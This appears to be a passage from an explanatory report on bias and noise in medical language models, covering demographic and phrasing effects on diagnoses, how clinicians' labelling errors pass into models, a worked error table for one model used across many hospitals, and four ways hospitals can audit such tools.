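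Larger tests can detect much smaller effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays in which only the description of the patient changed. On a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.04 points better than men's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it 0.01 points worse. Differences this small would hardly ever change a patient's treatment.

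Tests that change only a patient's stated sex or ethnicity can miss bias triggered by how the patient speaks. In Gourabathina's experiment, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen lost more accuracy when the patient's way of speaking changed than when the patient's sex did. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold the facts of a case in different voices. For one dementia case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease when it was told in a clinician's voice, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when the voice reflected the patient's culture. A model could therefore ignore a patient's stated ethnicity and still serve some ethnic groups worse because of how they describe their symptoms.

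### How human errors get into a model

Models learn from what people have written and decided, so they can inherit people's errors. The effect depends on whether those errors are random or mostly in the same direction.

Suppose a patient's true chance of an embolism is 30%. If half the doctors who labelled the training cases said 10% and half said 50%, a model trained on many such labels would estimate about 30%, because the doctors' noise would largely average out. If all of them said 10%, the model would learn that error and give every user the same 10% estimate. With few labels, or labels from a single doctor, even noise can leave a lasting error in the model.

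*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* gives the example of clinicians who underestimate tall patients' pain. A model trained to reproduce their pain scores would do the same. Deleting height from the data might not help, because the model could still infer it from weight or a drug dose.

Bias can also affect which diseases doctors look for, and the diagnoses they miss make a disease look rarer in the data than it is. In their study of anchoring, Ly and colleagues found that emergency doctors diagnosed fewer embolisms when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, although by 30 days the rates were about the same with or without that mention. A model trained on the emergency diagnoses would predict that such patients rarely have embolisms and recommend testing them even less. Training it on the 30-day outcomes would avoid most of this error.

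Much of the bias in LLMs seems to come from the general text they learn from first, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) argues. Later training can add more, since human ratings of AI answers are noisy, as Borgohain and Mariathas found. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that a small model trained to imitate a larger one may copy the larger model's errors and look reliable because it repeats them consistently.

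### One model in many hospitals

If many hospitals adopt one model and follow its advice, their clinicians' judgments vary less. Whether patients benefit depends on the model's bias. The error equation illustrates this with invented figures, in percentage points of estimated risk.

| | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2 | 16 | 4 + 256 = 260 |
| Model A | 8 | 3 | 64 + 9 = 73 |
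| Model B | 18 | 3 | 324 + 9 = 333 |

Model A has four times the clinicians' bias but far less total error. Model B has more total error than the clinicians. A noise audit could not reveal this difference between the models, because both have a noise of 3. A model with that much noise has less total error than these clinicians as long as its bias is below about 15.8.

Averaging several judgments reduces the clinicians' error more than Model B's. Averaging four independent clinicians would cut their mean squared error to 4 + 256 ÷ 4 = 68, slightly below Model A's. Averaging four runs of Model B would only cut its error from 333 to about 326. A second opinion from another hospital does not protect a patient if both hospitals rely on Model B.

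A model's bias may also affect only one group of patients. Suppose a model has no bias for 90% of patients but its estimates are 25 points too low for the other 10%, with a noise of 3 points in both groups. Its mean squared error over all patients is about 72, well below the clinicians' 260. For the smaller group, however, it is 634, more than twice the clinicians' error.

Shared errors are easier to correct, because a developer who finds one can fix it everywhere at once, while hospitals can't retrain thousands of clinicians that quickly. But an update can also introduce a new error at every site, and no colleague will be working differently enough to notice it.

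### Four ways to check a tool

Repeated runs are a noise audit for AI. They are easier to do than a human noise audit because an LLM in a new conversation with its memory switched off can't recognise a case it has seen. A few runs are weak evidence of consistency, because a model that gives a different answer 20% of the time will still give three identical answers in a row about half the time. Taking the majority answer of many runs can reduce harm. Lopez and colleagues found that it removed most of the potentially fatal steps that models had copied from doctors. But Gourabathina and colleagues used the majority answer of three runs throughout, and their models' advice still changed with the wording.

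Testing a model on reworded cases reveals weaknesses that an average score hides, such as GPT-4o's trouble with colourful language. Hospitals don't have to write every test themselves. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes 415 test items that physicians selected or wrote, with planted biases, altered identities and altered wording. So far such tests have been useful for finding faults, which then still have to be fixed.

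**Comparing several different models** can reveal a doubtful answer when they disagree. Landon and colleagues recommend this in a post for Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. There is some evidence that it helps. In the second trial by Qazi's group, the traffic light that improved doctors' scores drew on ratings from three other LLMs. Agreement is less informative because models often make the same errors. In the dementia case, most of the 11 models changed their diagnosis together.

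**Testing on local patients** is the only one of the four that compares the tool's answers with actual outcomes in the hospital's own patients. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* warns that good results on training data don't guarantee good results elsewhere. The argument for local testing is sound, but none of these studies measured how much harm it prevents. A hospital would also need about 200 patients from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a tool errs in 20% of one group and 10% of the other, and it would have to repeat the test after a major update.
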